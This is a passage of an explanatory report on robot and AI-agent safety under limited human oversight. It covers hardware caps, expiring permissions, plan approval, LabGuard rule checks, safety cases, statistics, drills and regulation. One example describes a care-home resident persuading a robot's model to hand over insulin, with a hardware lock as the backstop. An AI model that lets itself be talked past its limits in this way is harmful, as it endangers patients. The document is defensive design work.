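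A robot that people have little time to oversee needs a cap on its speed and force. Halving the speed reduces the energy of an impact to a quarter. Separate hardware should enforce the cap, such as a motor drive that cuts the power above a set speed, because a fault or update in the main software could otherwise remove it. This hardware also has to control the brakes, because cutting the motor's power doesn't stop a loaded robot from rolling down a ramp.

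Whether a force cap is safe depends on what the robot is holding. A cap chosen for a padded gripper does not protect people once the robot picks up a knife, because the blade concentrates the same force on a much smaller area. A push of 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag, exerts 5 newtons per square centimetre when spread over 10 cm² of padding, but 5,000 newtons per square centimetre when a knife edge touches 0.01 cm² of skin.

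Designers also restrict which tools and objects a robot may handle. A list of approved objects keeps the robot away from knives and bleach only if it can recognise them. In Sun and colleagues' tests with a doll, GPT-6 Sol never recognised it and described it as a bag. A list can also allow objects that are dangerous together, such as bleach and an acidic descaler, because a cleaning robot may need both. Locking one of them in a cupboard prevents the robot from mixing them, even if it can't tell them apart.

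A geofence is a boundary on a map that the robot may not cross. The robot has to start braking before it reaches the boundary. At 1 metre per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, braking of 2 m/s² and a position error of up to 0.30 metres, it needs a margin of 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.65 metres. The geofence fails if the map is wrong, as it was for the lane edge in the Cruise crash, or if the robot loses track of where it is. At the top of a staircase, a raised kerb that the wheels can't climb is a good second barrier.

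Staged release limits who is exposed to a robot while there is still little evidence of its safety. The robot first works in an empty building, then among trained staff, then around supervised visitors, and only then among the public. Eide and Holt propose a scheme that their employer, Wybe Labs, developed, in which each permission covers one robot, one kind of task and one site. In their example for a care institution, the permission stays provisional until the robot has worked at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows one intervention in 400 hours. At 400 hours, a robot with twice the permitted rate would still meet this condition by chance about 41% of the time, and one with four times the rate about 9% of the time. Eide and Holt acknowledge that their proposed thresholds lack empirical validation.

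Evidence from earlier stages can also stop applying to a robot. Months without trouble among trained staff reveal little about how safe the robot is around toddlers, and a software update can change how it behaves. Eide and Holt would not count evidence from an institution towards use in private homes. Their scheme would also suspend the permission automatically after a minor injury or a near miss.

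### Permission that expires

A time-limited permission, or lease, ends unless someone or something renews it. Much of the recent work on leases concerns software agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on a computer. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), an agent's extra permission to read data lasts up to 60 minutes, and its extra permission to change data lasts up to 20. The system that issued the permission withdraws it, so expiry doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. The equivalent for a robot is a motor controller that keeps the wheels turning only while it receives a regular signal.

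A robot can be set to stop when it loses a regular contact signal, but designers have to choose how many missing signals to tolerate. Suppose the signal comes every half second and 1% of signals are lost at random. A robot that stopped at the first missing signal would stop needlessly more than 500 times in an eight-hour shift. If it waits for three missing in a row, it stops needlessly about once in 17 shifts, but at 1 metre per second it can travel 1.5 metres before it starts to brake. Real losses often come in bursts, for example when a robot enters a lift, so designers have to measure them in the building where the robot will work.

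An action can continue after the permission for it expires. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) warns that a system may finish work it has already accepted without checking the permission again. A robot arm with a second of planned movement stored in memory could do the same, so the motor controller has to check the permission at every command.

Two permissions can also combine to allow an action nobody intended. For example, a robot that may carry bleach in the basement and may enter the children's ward could take the bleach into the ward. To prevent this, *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) requires each action to be valid under a single lease.

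An automatic signal shows only that the network and the server are working. A person must renew a second, longer lease to confirm that the task still makes sense.

### Approving a whole plan

A person can approve everything the robot will do before it starts. The robot isn't moving yet, so the approver doesn't face the time pressure of supervising a moving car.

The approver should see the robot's route on a map, its top speed on each stretch, what it will pick up and where it will put it, and where it will stop if something goes wrong. They also need to see what the robot will do if a door is shut or a box is missing. Alt scored plans with several branches by their least safe branch, which is a sensible rule for approvers too. Highlighting changes since the last approved plan makes an unusual step easier to spot.

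A separate program then checks every command against the approved plan and blocks any that would exceed its limits. Fjørtoft and Rødseth distinguish between a ship that follows a set program and one that may deviate from it within agreed limits. Approval for a delivery might let the robot carry one particular box, move up to half a metre either side of the route and take up to 20 minutes. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) similarly limits a software agent's approval to one action, in one context, for a set period.

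The robot needs a new approval if it has to leave the permitted route, handle something that isn't in the plan, try a different method after a step fails, or run past its time limit. A software update or a new map should also cancel any open approvals, because the approver judged how the robot would behave with the old software or map.

People may approve plans without checking them. If someone sees 200 plans a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, a dangerous plan comes up about once every five days, so quick approval is nearly always harmless. Asking for approval more often can make this problem worse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that too many requests cause fatigue, while too few leave outdated permissions in force.

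It is better to have the approver examine a standard route carefully once and then review only exceptions. If 5% of trips are exceptions, the approver sees ten plans a day and can spend several minutes on each. Alt suggests that a person who overrides a robot's refusal should have to acknowledge the specific hazard, and approvers of risky plans could do the same instead of clicking "yes". Managers can also test approvers by mixing in faulty plans that the robot would never carry out. If an approver catches 12 out of 20, approval is useful but other safeguards are needed too.

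Conditions also change after approval. If a corridor is empty now and someone enters it every ten minutes on average, the chance that nobody has entered is 95% after 30 seconds but only 37% after ten minutes. People should therefore approve things that change slowly, such as the route and the load, and the robot's sensors should check the rest just before each step. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a method for software agents that rechecks the conditions for an action immediately beforehand and blocks the action if they have changed.

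### Turning written rules into machine checks

Laboratories and hospitals already have written safety rules, but a motor controller can't interpret written language. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) uses such rules to steer the robot's model and relies on the model to interpret and follow them. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) instead translates each rule in advance into a check that runs without a language model.

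One of their examples is a rule for hydrochloric acid: "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations." A trained language model turns this into a form with six fields:

- type of rule: incompatible chemicals
- substances: hydrochloric acid and sodium hypochlorite (bleach)
- actions covered: pour, transfer and mix
- condition: the receiving container must not already hold an incompatible substance
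- severity: high
- response: block the action

A compiler then selects the matching check from a fixed library and rejects any form it can't use. While the robot works, the check compares each proposed action with a record of what every container holds. If the robot is about to pour acid into a beaker of bleach, the check blocks the movement.

The language model was trained on 203 rules, reworded to make 812 examples. Yang and colleagues tested the compiled checks in a simulated laboratory, using rules from types of sources that were not in the training data. Unsafe events occurred in 23.8% of runs, compared with 39.5% when the same model translated the rules without this training. Both sets of runs used checks, so the comparison shows the benefit of better translation but not of having checks at all.

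In a replay of 70 scripted dangerous scenarios, LabGuard's checks caught 41, compared with 7 for a system without them. Checks compiled from correct, human-labelled rules caught 54, so 13 of the misses were due to translation errors. The remaining 16 scenarios needed kinds of check that LabGuard doesn't have, such as one for chemical reactions that give off heat.

LabGuard changed or blocked at most 0.5% of the robot's control steps on any of 14 simulated tasks, and the robot succeeded at least as often as it did without LabGuard. But each step lasts only about a twentieth of a second, and 0.5% of a 500-step run is two or three steps, so LabGuard could have intervened in every run. The low rate also doesn't prove that the robot was safe, because the safety layer itself counted the violations and any hazard it missed would not appear in the results.

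Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation does not establish safety in a real laboratory. If someone there topped up a bottle without updating the record, the check could allow a mixture it was meant to block. A chemist should read every translated rule before use and test it on actions it should allow and actions it should block.

### A hospital delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries medicines from a hospital's pharmacy to its wards at night, when few staff are around to watch it. The table gives a possible set of limits.

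| Hazard | Limit | What enforces it | What ends the permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient steps out of a doorway | 0.75 m/s past doors | Speed limiter and laser scanner | Scanner fault |
| The robot falls down the stairs | No entry within 1 m of the stairs | Geofence and a raised kerb | Position error above 30 cm |
| Someone takes the wrong medicine | Box opens only for a nurse's badge on the right ward | Lock with its own controller | Label doesn't match the order |
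| The robot can't see in the dark | Lower speed at 11 lux or less | Light sensor and speed limiter | Infrared camera fails in the dark |

The speed limit is based on the robot's stopping distance. The robot reacts in 0.15 seconds and brakes gently, at 1 m/s², to keep its load upright. At 0.75 m/s it needs 39 cm to stop, so if a patient steps out 60 cm ahead and stands still, the robot stops about 20 cm away.

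The 11 lux threshold comes from Osborne and Hawkins's office delivery robot, which would be effectively blind if the lights and its infrared camera failed together. They recommend checking that the robot has slowed down, and leaving a gap between the thresholds for slowing down and speeding up. For example, the hospital robot could return to normal speed only above 15 lux, so that it doesn't keep switching speeds in flickering light.

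The lock protects patients even if the robot's model makes a mistake. Eide and Holt describe a care home resident who tells a robot, "Give me my insulin." The robot should decline and call a nurse, but if the resident persuades the model to hand over the insulin, the box stays locked.

At 2.00 a.m. a nurse approves a delivery that normally takes eight minutes. The approval covers this robot, this box and this route for 20 minutes, and the robot also needs a signal from the hospital's server every half second. At 2.05 the lift breaks down while the robot is waiting for it. The signal continues because the network still works, but the approval expires at 2.20.

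The robot then follows the fallback sequence that Eide and Holt propose. It secures its load, announces its status, withdraws to a safe position, notifies the responsible person and waits. The original approval must include a parking place and a slow route to it, and both must remain permitted after all other permissions lapse. Otherwise the robot would have to stay in front of the lift, where it could block a patient's bed.

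The nurse can approve a new route through another lift or fetch the medicine herself. If a patient needs a drug within 15 minutes and fetching it from the robot takes six, the robot's permission has to expire after nine minutes. A normal trip takes eight minutes, which leaves only one to spare, so a person should probably carry that drug from the start.

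## Making and checking the case that a robot is safe

The hospital has limits on its delivery robot, but someone still has to show that those limits work. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. If nobody can stop the robot in time, the argument can't depend on a person catching hazards that the design doesn't address.

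### The eight stages of SACE

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build such a case. The University of York first issued the guidance in 2022 and revised it in July 2026. Engineers repeat its eight stages as the design changes. The last column of the table applies each stage to a robot that no one can stop in time.

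| Stage | Task | What it demands without timely help |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Define what the robot does alone, and in what conditions | List the duties left to people, and remove any they can't do in time |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Examine each decision the robot makes | Include the odd situations an operator would normally sort out |
| 3. Safe operating concept | State how the robot must behave | Set stricter limits for use after a fault |
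| 4. Safety requirements | Divide these rules among the robot's parts | Give each part a share of the available time |
| 5. Design | Choose the architecture | Add an independent monitor, and backups that don't fail in the same way |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Look for dangers the design itself creates | Prepare an automatic response to each |
| 7. Outside the context | Plan for conditions beyond the limits | Detect the boundary early and reach a low-risk state |
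| 8. Verification | Test, simulate or prove the requirements | Show that the automatic response is fast enough |

In the second stage, engineers compare what is in front of the robot with what the robot has detected. A robot that has detected an object in its path can slow down, steer around it or stop. If it hasn't detected the object, it can't respond to it, and the only protection left is something the robot does anyway, such as driving slowly. False detections can also cause harm. A car that stops for a cyclist who isn't there may be hit from behind.

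The seventh stage allows the robot to hand control to a person, but the company has to assess whether that person can take over safely. Hawkins and colleagues report that drivers have needed around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that gives about 27 seconds for recovering from a secondary task. The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds ends at the first touch of the controls, so a safety case that treated it as the time to regain full control would understate that time by a factor of roughly ten. Hawkins and colleagues also warn that a person who misunderstands what the robot is doing may override a safe action and make things worse.

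SACE covers only one robot at a time, and only work done before release. Waymo could have followed it for each car and still had trouble in the San Francisco blackout, because hundreds of cars were queuing for the same staff. SACE also assumes that someone else has defined "sufficiently safe". The UK Law Commission asked the public whether a driverless car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver. No option won a majority.

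### One branch of a safety case

Here is how one branch might look for the hospital robot, with invented test results.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | If a patient steps out of a doorway 60 cm ahead and stands still, the robot stops without touching them |
| Required response time | 0.29 seconds from when the patient becomes visible to when the brakes engage |
| Evidence | Slowest measured response of 0.15 seconds, and 300 trials with a dummy without contact |
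| Remaining doubt | Wet floors, patients who keep walking, and objects the scanner misses, such as a thin crutch |

The response time follows from the robot's speed limit. At 0.75 m/s, braking at 1 m/s², the robot needs 28 cm to stop. If the designers reserve another 10 cm for measurement errors, 22 cm remain, which the robot covers in 0.29 seconds. In the robot-arm experiment, people took about half a second on average to press a stop button they were already holding. The safety case therefore can't include a nurse with a stop button as protection against this hazard.

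Each doubt should lead to another test or a tighter limit. If a wet floor halves the braking force, the robot needs 67 cm to stop and hits the patient, even though it responds in 0.15 seconds. The hospital could lower the robot's speed limit for passing doors or keep it out of freshly mopped corridors.

### Finding late interventions with STPA

Some hazards arise even when every part works as designed. Engineers can look for these with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method Nancy Leveson developed at MIT that treats safety as a control problem. They list the losses they want to prevent, draw who or what controls what, identify control actions that would be unsafe in some situations, and work out how each could happen.

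Negri applied STPA to Amazon's mobile warehouse robots in a presentation at MIT in March 2026. The table gives four of the nine unsafe control actions he lists.

| Command | How it goes wrong | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The controller doesn't give it | A person is within braking distance, but the robot's picture of the scene has a gap |
| Stop | It comes too late | A person is within braking distance, and an overloaded fleet slows the software |
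| Stop | It lasts too long | The software mistakes an object for a hazard, and the robot blocks the way |
| Resume | It comes too soon | A person is still 0.8 metres away when the software regains confidence |

In Negri's overload scenario, the delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds, which can make a robot stop too late. Suppose the robot travels at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², and a person is standing 1.2 metres ahead. With the short delay, it needs 1.04 metres to stop, which leaves 16 cm between it and the person. With the long delay, it needs 1.36 metres, so it hits the person at about 0.8 m/s. It would have stopped in time if it had measured the delay and slowed to 1.85 m/s beforehand.

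A requirement for fast stopping can fail to cover this hazard if timing starts too late. Negri's 100-millisecond target for a stop command is measured from when the robot detects a person. If the overload delays detection, the robot can meet this target and still hit someone. Timing should start when the person first becomes visible, which is also when the oversight window begins.

STPA applies to human controllers too. In the existing design that Negri describes, the operator receives only periodic logs, so they learn of a late stop only after it has happened. Interference can also block an emergency stop sent by radio without the robot detecting the loss.

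Negri's proposed safety supervisor is a layer of software between the operator and the robot's navigation. One part checks for unfamiliar inputs, failing sensors and growing delays. Another predicts where the robot is heading, and a third selects a level of response, such as slowing down or making an emergency stop. The operator would get live safety figures and could still override the robot.

The robot would also have to confirm each safety command within 10 milliseconds, and the supervisor would resend an unconfirmed command up to three times. If each message has an independent 1% chance of being lost, all four attempts would fail for only one command in 100 million. But a 50-millisecond burst of interference could block all four.

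The framework was still in development in March 2026, and Amazon was working on the analysis, design and simulation. But the presentation lists all eight safety requirements as satisfied, which at that stage can only mean that the design includes something intended to meet each one.

### What a record without accidents proves

If harmful events happen independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. After *n* miles without an event, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore

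*r* ≈ 3/*n*

The same rule applies to trials and hours. The hospital robot's 300 trials without contact show, with 95% confidence, that it fails in at most about 1% of such encounters. If patients step out in front of it three times a night, that bound still allows about 11 collisions a year.

*Driving to Safety*, a study by Kalra and Paddock (2016) for the research institute RAND, applied this rule to driverless cars. Human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles with no deaths, about 435 million with one, or about 578 million with two.

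Even a fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of passing this test by driving 275 million miles without a death. Companies therefore also compare injuries and airbag deployments, which happen often enough to measure sooner. However, fewer minor crashes don't guarantee fewer deaths.

Amazon's planned trials are far too short to show that serious injuries are rare. Ten robots running around the clock for 30 days would log 7,200 hours. If nobody is hurt, the trial would rule out only rates above one injury in 2,400 hours. The next trial, with 120 robots for six months, would lower that limit to about one in 175,000 hours if it also had no injuries. In a fleet of a million robots, the scale Negri has in mind, that rate would mean nearly six injuries an hour. The real rate is presumably far lower, but the trials couldn't establish this on their own.

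### Software updates, simulation and fault injection

A software update can make much of this evidence obsolete, because the earlier miles show how the old software drove. The school bus fault in Waymo's August 2025 release is an example. A fleet driving 10 million miles a month would need more than two years to reach 275 million. If the company changed the driving software every month, each version would cover less than a twentieth of that distance.

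A company shouldn't have to start again from zero after an update that can't affect driving, such as a new menu on the passenger's screen, but it does have to show that the screen software is properly separated from the driving software. For other changes, engineers can replay recorded situations with the new version, examine every case where it behaves differently, and release it to a few robots first. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are still useful evidence of how the company develops and checks its software, but they come from many versions.

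Simulation can provide evidence on rare events much sooner than road testing. Suppose a child runs in front of a car once in 100,000 miles (an invented figure), and the company wants at most one resulting collision in 100 million miles. The car must then hit the child in no more than one encounter in 1,000. By the rule of three, 3,000 varied simulated encounters without a collision would support this, whereas road testing would take 300 million miles. This works only if the simulated children behave like real ones and the company has correctly estimated how often real children run out.

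Hawkins and colleagues recommend justifying how well a simulation represents the real world, and describe connecting real components to it to make it more realistic. They also discuss mathematical proof, which covers every state in a model but can't show that the model matches the robot, and advise combining it with testing.

Passing a simulation also depends on the threshold the company sets. Negri's target is to detect at least 98% of hazards across 50,000 scenarios, so a system could miss 1,000 of them and still pass. Someone would have to check which ones it missed, because repeatedly failing to see people who are kneeling is a different problem from the same number of failures spread over many situations.

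In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause a fault, for example by covering a sensor, delaying messages or feeding in old images, and check how the robot responds. Negri proposes that the robot slow to 0.5 metres per second within two seconds of any such fault, in every test. A robot that starts at 2 metres per second and brakes as late as this limit allows would travel more than 3 metres before slowing to 0.5. The test therefore also needs to measure whether anyone standing in that space would have been safe.

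### Testing the people

Companies test their robots far more than they test the people who are supposed to help the robots. If a safety case relies on a remote agent, it needs evidence of how agents perform on ordinary shifts as well as in the laboratory.

Unannounced drills can provide this. The company inserts a staged hazard into an agent's normal work, using recorded video and a simulated robot so that a mistake can't hurt anyone. It measures the time from when the hazard becomes visible to when the robot would have received the command. Drills should also include harmless scenes, since needless interventions can be dangerous. Saghafian and colleagues cite a finding that skilled operators are better at not intervening when it isn't necessary.

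Frequent drills make agents more alert, so the results may look better than real performance. But if the company keeps running drills that often, agents will also be more alert during real incidents. The company could compare response times after a busy week of drills with those after a quiet month, and use the slower ones in its safety case.

The number of drills needed depends on what share of late responses the company can accept. If 59 drills in a row get a response on time, the company can be 95% confident that at least 95% of responses are on time. To show the same for 99% of responses, it needs 299 drills in a row without a late one. A missed hazard has to count as a late response, because leaving it out would remove the most dangerous cases from the data.

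A surge test simulates many robots requesting help at once. The company can raise the rate of requests until the queue starts to grow, and record the longest response time. In the earlier model of Waymo's fleet, the queue starts to grow at 140 requests a minute. The test should take place at night, when the fewest people are on duty, and include calls from emergency crews. Waymo has a specially trained US team for collisions and contact with the police, according to Axios, and a real emergency would overload that team too. The company should decide in advance at what queue length it will withdraw cars from the road.

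Wrong-answer tests check whether a robot stays safe when the agent helping it makes a mistake. For example, on a closed track, a tester tells a car that a school bus has its signals off when they are flashing. Companies say their cars ignore dangerous advice, and this test would show how often they do. If agents get one answer in 100 wrong and the car acts on three in ten of those wrong answers, three requests in 1,000 would end in a wrong action. Measuring both rates for each type of question shows whether to retrain the agents or change the car.

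### The rules in December 2026

Few rules on human oversight specify how quickly a person must respond, and several of the newest were not yet in effect in December 2026.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Oversight and response time |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | People must be able to oversee and stop high-risk systems. No fixed time |
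| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | A supervisor must be able to stop an autonomous mobile machine remotely. No fixed time |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Published, voluntary | Covers stops and safe distances for industrial robots. No fixed time for a remote supervisor |
| UL 4600, third edition | Published in 2023, voluntary | Calls for a safety case that covers human roles. No fixed time |
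| UN Regulation 157 | In force since 2021 | Normally gives a driver at least ten seconds to take over |
| UN Regulation 185 | Draft, expected in early 2027 | Requires a safety case for driverless cars. Does not define remote assistance |
| US federal law | No standard for remote assistance | None |
| California law | In force since 1 July 2026 | Two minutes to start directing cars out of an emergency area |

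Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that this requirement has been postponed. It will apply first to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and later to AI built into products with their own EU safety laws. The Act exempts military systems and leaves cars and drones mostly to their own approval rules, so Article 14 won't directly bind a robotaxi company. How it will apply to factory robots is less certain, because lawmakers disputed the Act's overlap with machinery law during the revision.

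The Machinery Regulation is more specific. The supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine must have a complete and accurate view of its movements and be warned of danger, and the machine must not run if the supervisory function is off. Even when these requirements are met, a supervisor can be too slow to prevent an accident. The older Machinery Directive applies until 20 January 2027.

The UN rules on driverless cars come in two versions, which explains the conflicting dates in the press. A UN vehicle forum adopted both on 24 June 2026, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected them to take effect in about a month. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives a similar timetable for the global technical regulation, the version the United States, Canada and China supported. But that version isn't binding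 in a country until the country writes it into its own law.

Regulation 185, the other version, lets a car approved in one participating country be sold in the others. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives countries six months to object, so the regulation can't take effect before the end of January 2027. To block it, more than a fifth of these countries would have to object, or at least 13 of the 62 parties reported in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Even if it takes effect, the regulation won't by itself permit driverless cars on public roads, as electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) points out. The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022 and widened them in 2026.

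Neither UN version makes clear what remote staff have to do. *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, describes a proposal to fix this. Regulation 185 refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination. The proposal would distinguish between remote monitoring, assistance and intervention. Any change may take a while, since GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2029 as the deadline for final drafts of the next amendments.

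In the United States, after its inquiry, Senator Edward J. Markey's office (2026) promised a bill with standards for delay, staff qualifications, location and reporting. The senator also asked NHTSA to investigate. NHTSA has asked for public comments on the UN text and how it might relate to future American rules (*Notice and Request for Comment*).

California has gone further on emergencies. State law now requires companies to keep a phone line for emergency crews, and new DMV rules require companies to answer it within 30 seconds. That would have helped in the San Francisco blackout. But there is no similar time limit for responding to a car waiting at a dark junction.

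### Who should check the case

The new UN rules rely heavily on documents that manufacturers write about their own cars. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained that the drafts depend more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring after release than on strict pass-fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise describes a "safety assurance" approach in place of explicit performance metrics.

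This approach makes sense because the company knows its robot best, and a fixed list of tests can't cover everything that happens on a street. Manufacturers can also tune a product to pass known tests, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions. A safety case makes the company explain why its evidence is sufficient and gives outsiders a specific argument to challenge.

Whoever writes a safety case usually wants to conclude that the system is safe. Hawkins and colleagues note that a car's engineers judge whether its risks are acceptable, while passengers and other road users bear them. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that BAE Systems had assumed the aircraft was safe when preparing its safety case. More than 40% of the hazards were still open when the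 company handed over the safety case.

The Nimrod also had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which was supposed to check the safety case. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ did not do so properly and still supported its approval. Hiring an outside firm is therefore not enough. An auditor paid by the company may be reluctant to raise problems for fear of losing the contract, and one who reads only the documents will miss whatever they leave out.

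The rules require different amounts of outside checking. UN Regulation 185 will require audits of a company's safety management, and the EU Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning. American car makers certify their own compliance with federal standards. China told the UN working group that its national rules would add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Hawkins and colleagues suggest that reviewers of a high-risk system's design may need to come from a different organisation.

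Companies object that full disclosure would reveal trade secrets and that outsiders may misread raw figures. These are reasonable grounds for not publishing everything, but not for withholding it from an auditor who must keep it confidential. Companies could still publish a few results, such as the slowest responses in drills, the longest wait in a surge test and the share of wrong answers the robot acted on.

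A regulator could let the company write the safety case but choose the auditor itself, and fund the audit through a fee on all companies. The auditor would need access to raw logs and the right to run tests that the company hasn't seen. For example, the auditor could visit the hospital at 2 a.m. and test the robot with a dummy, a crutch and spilled water.
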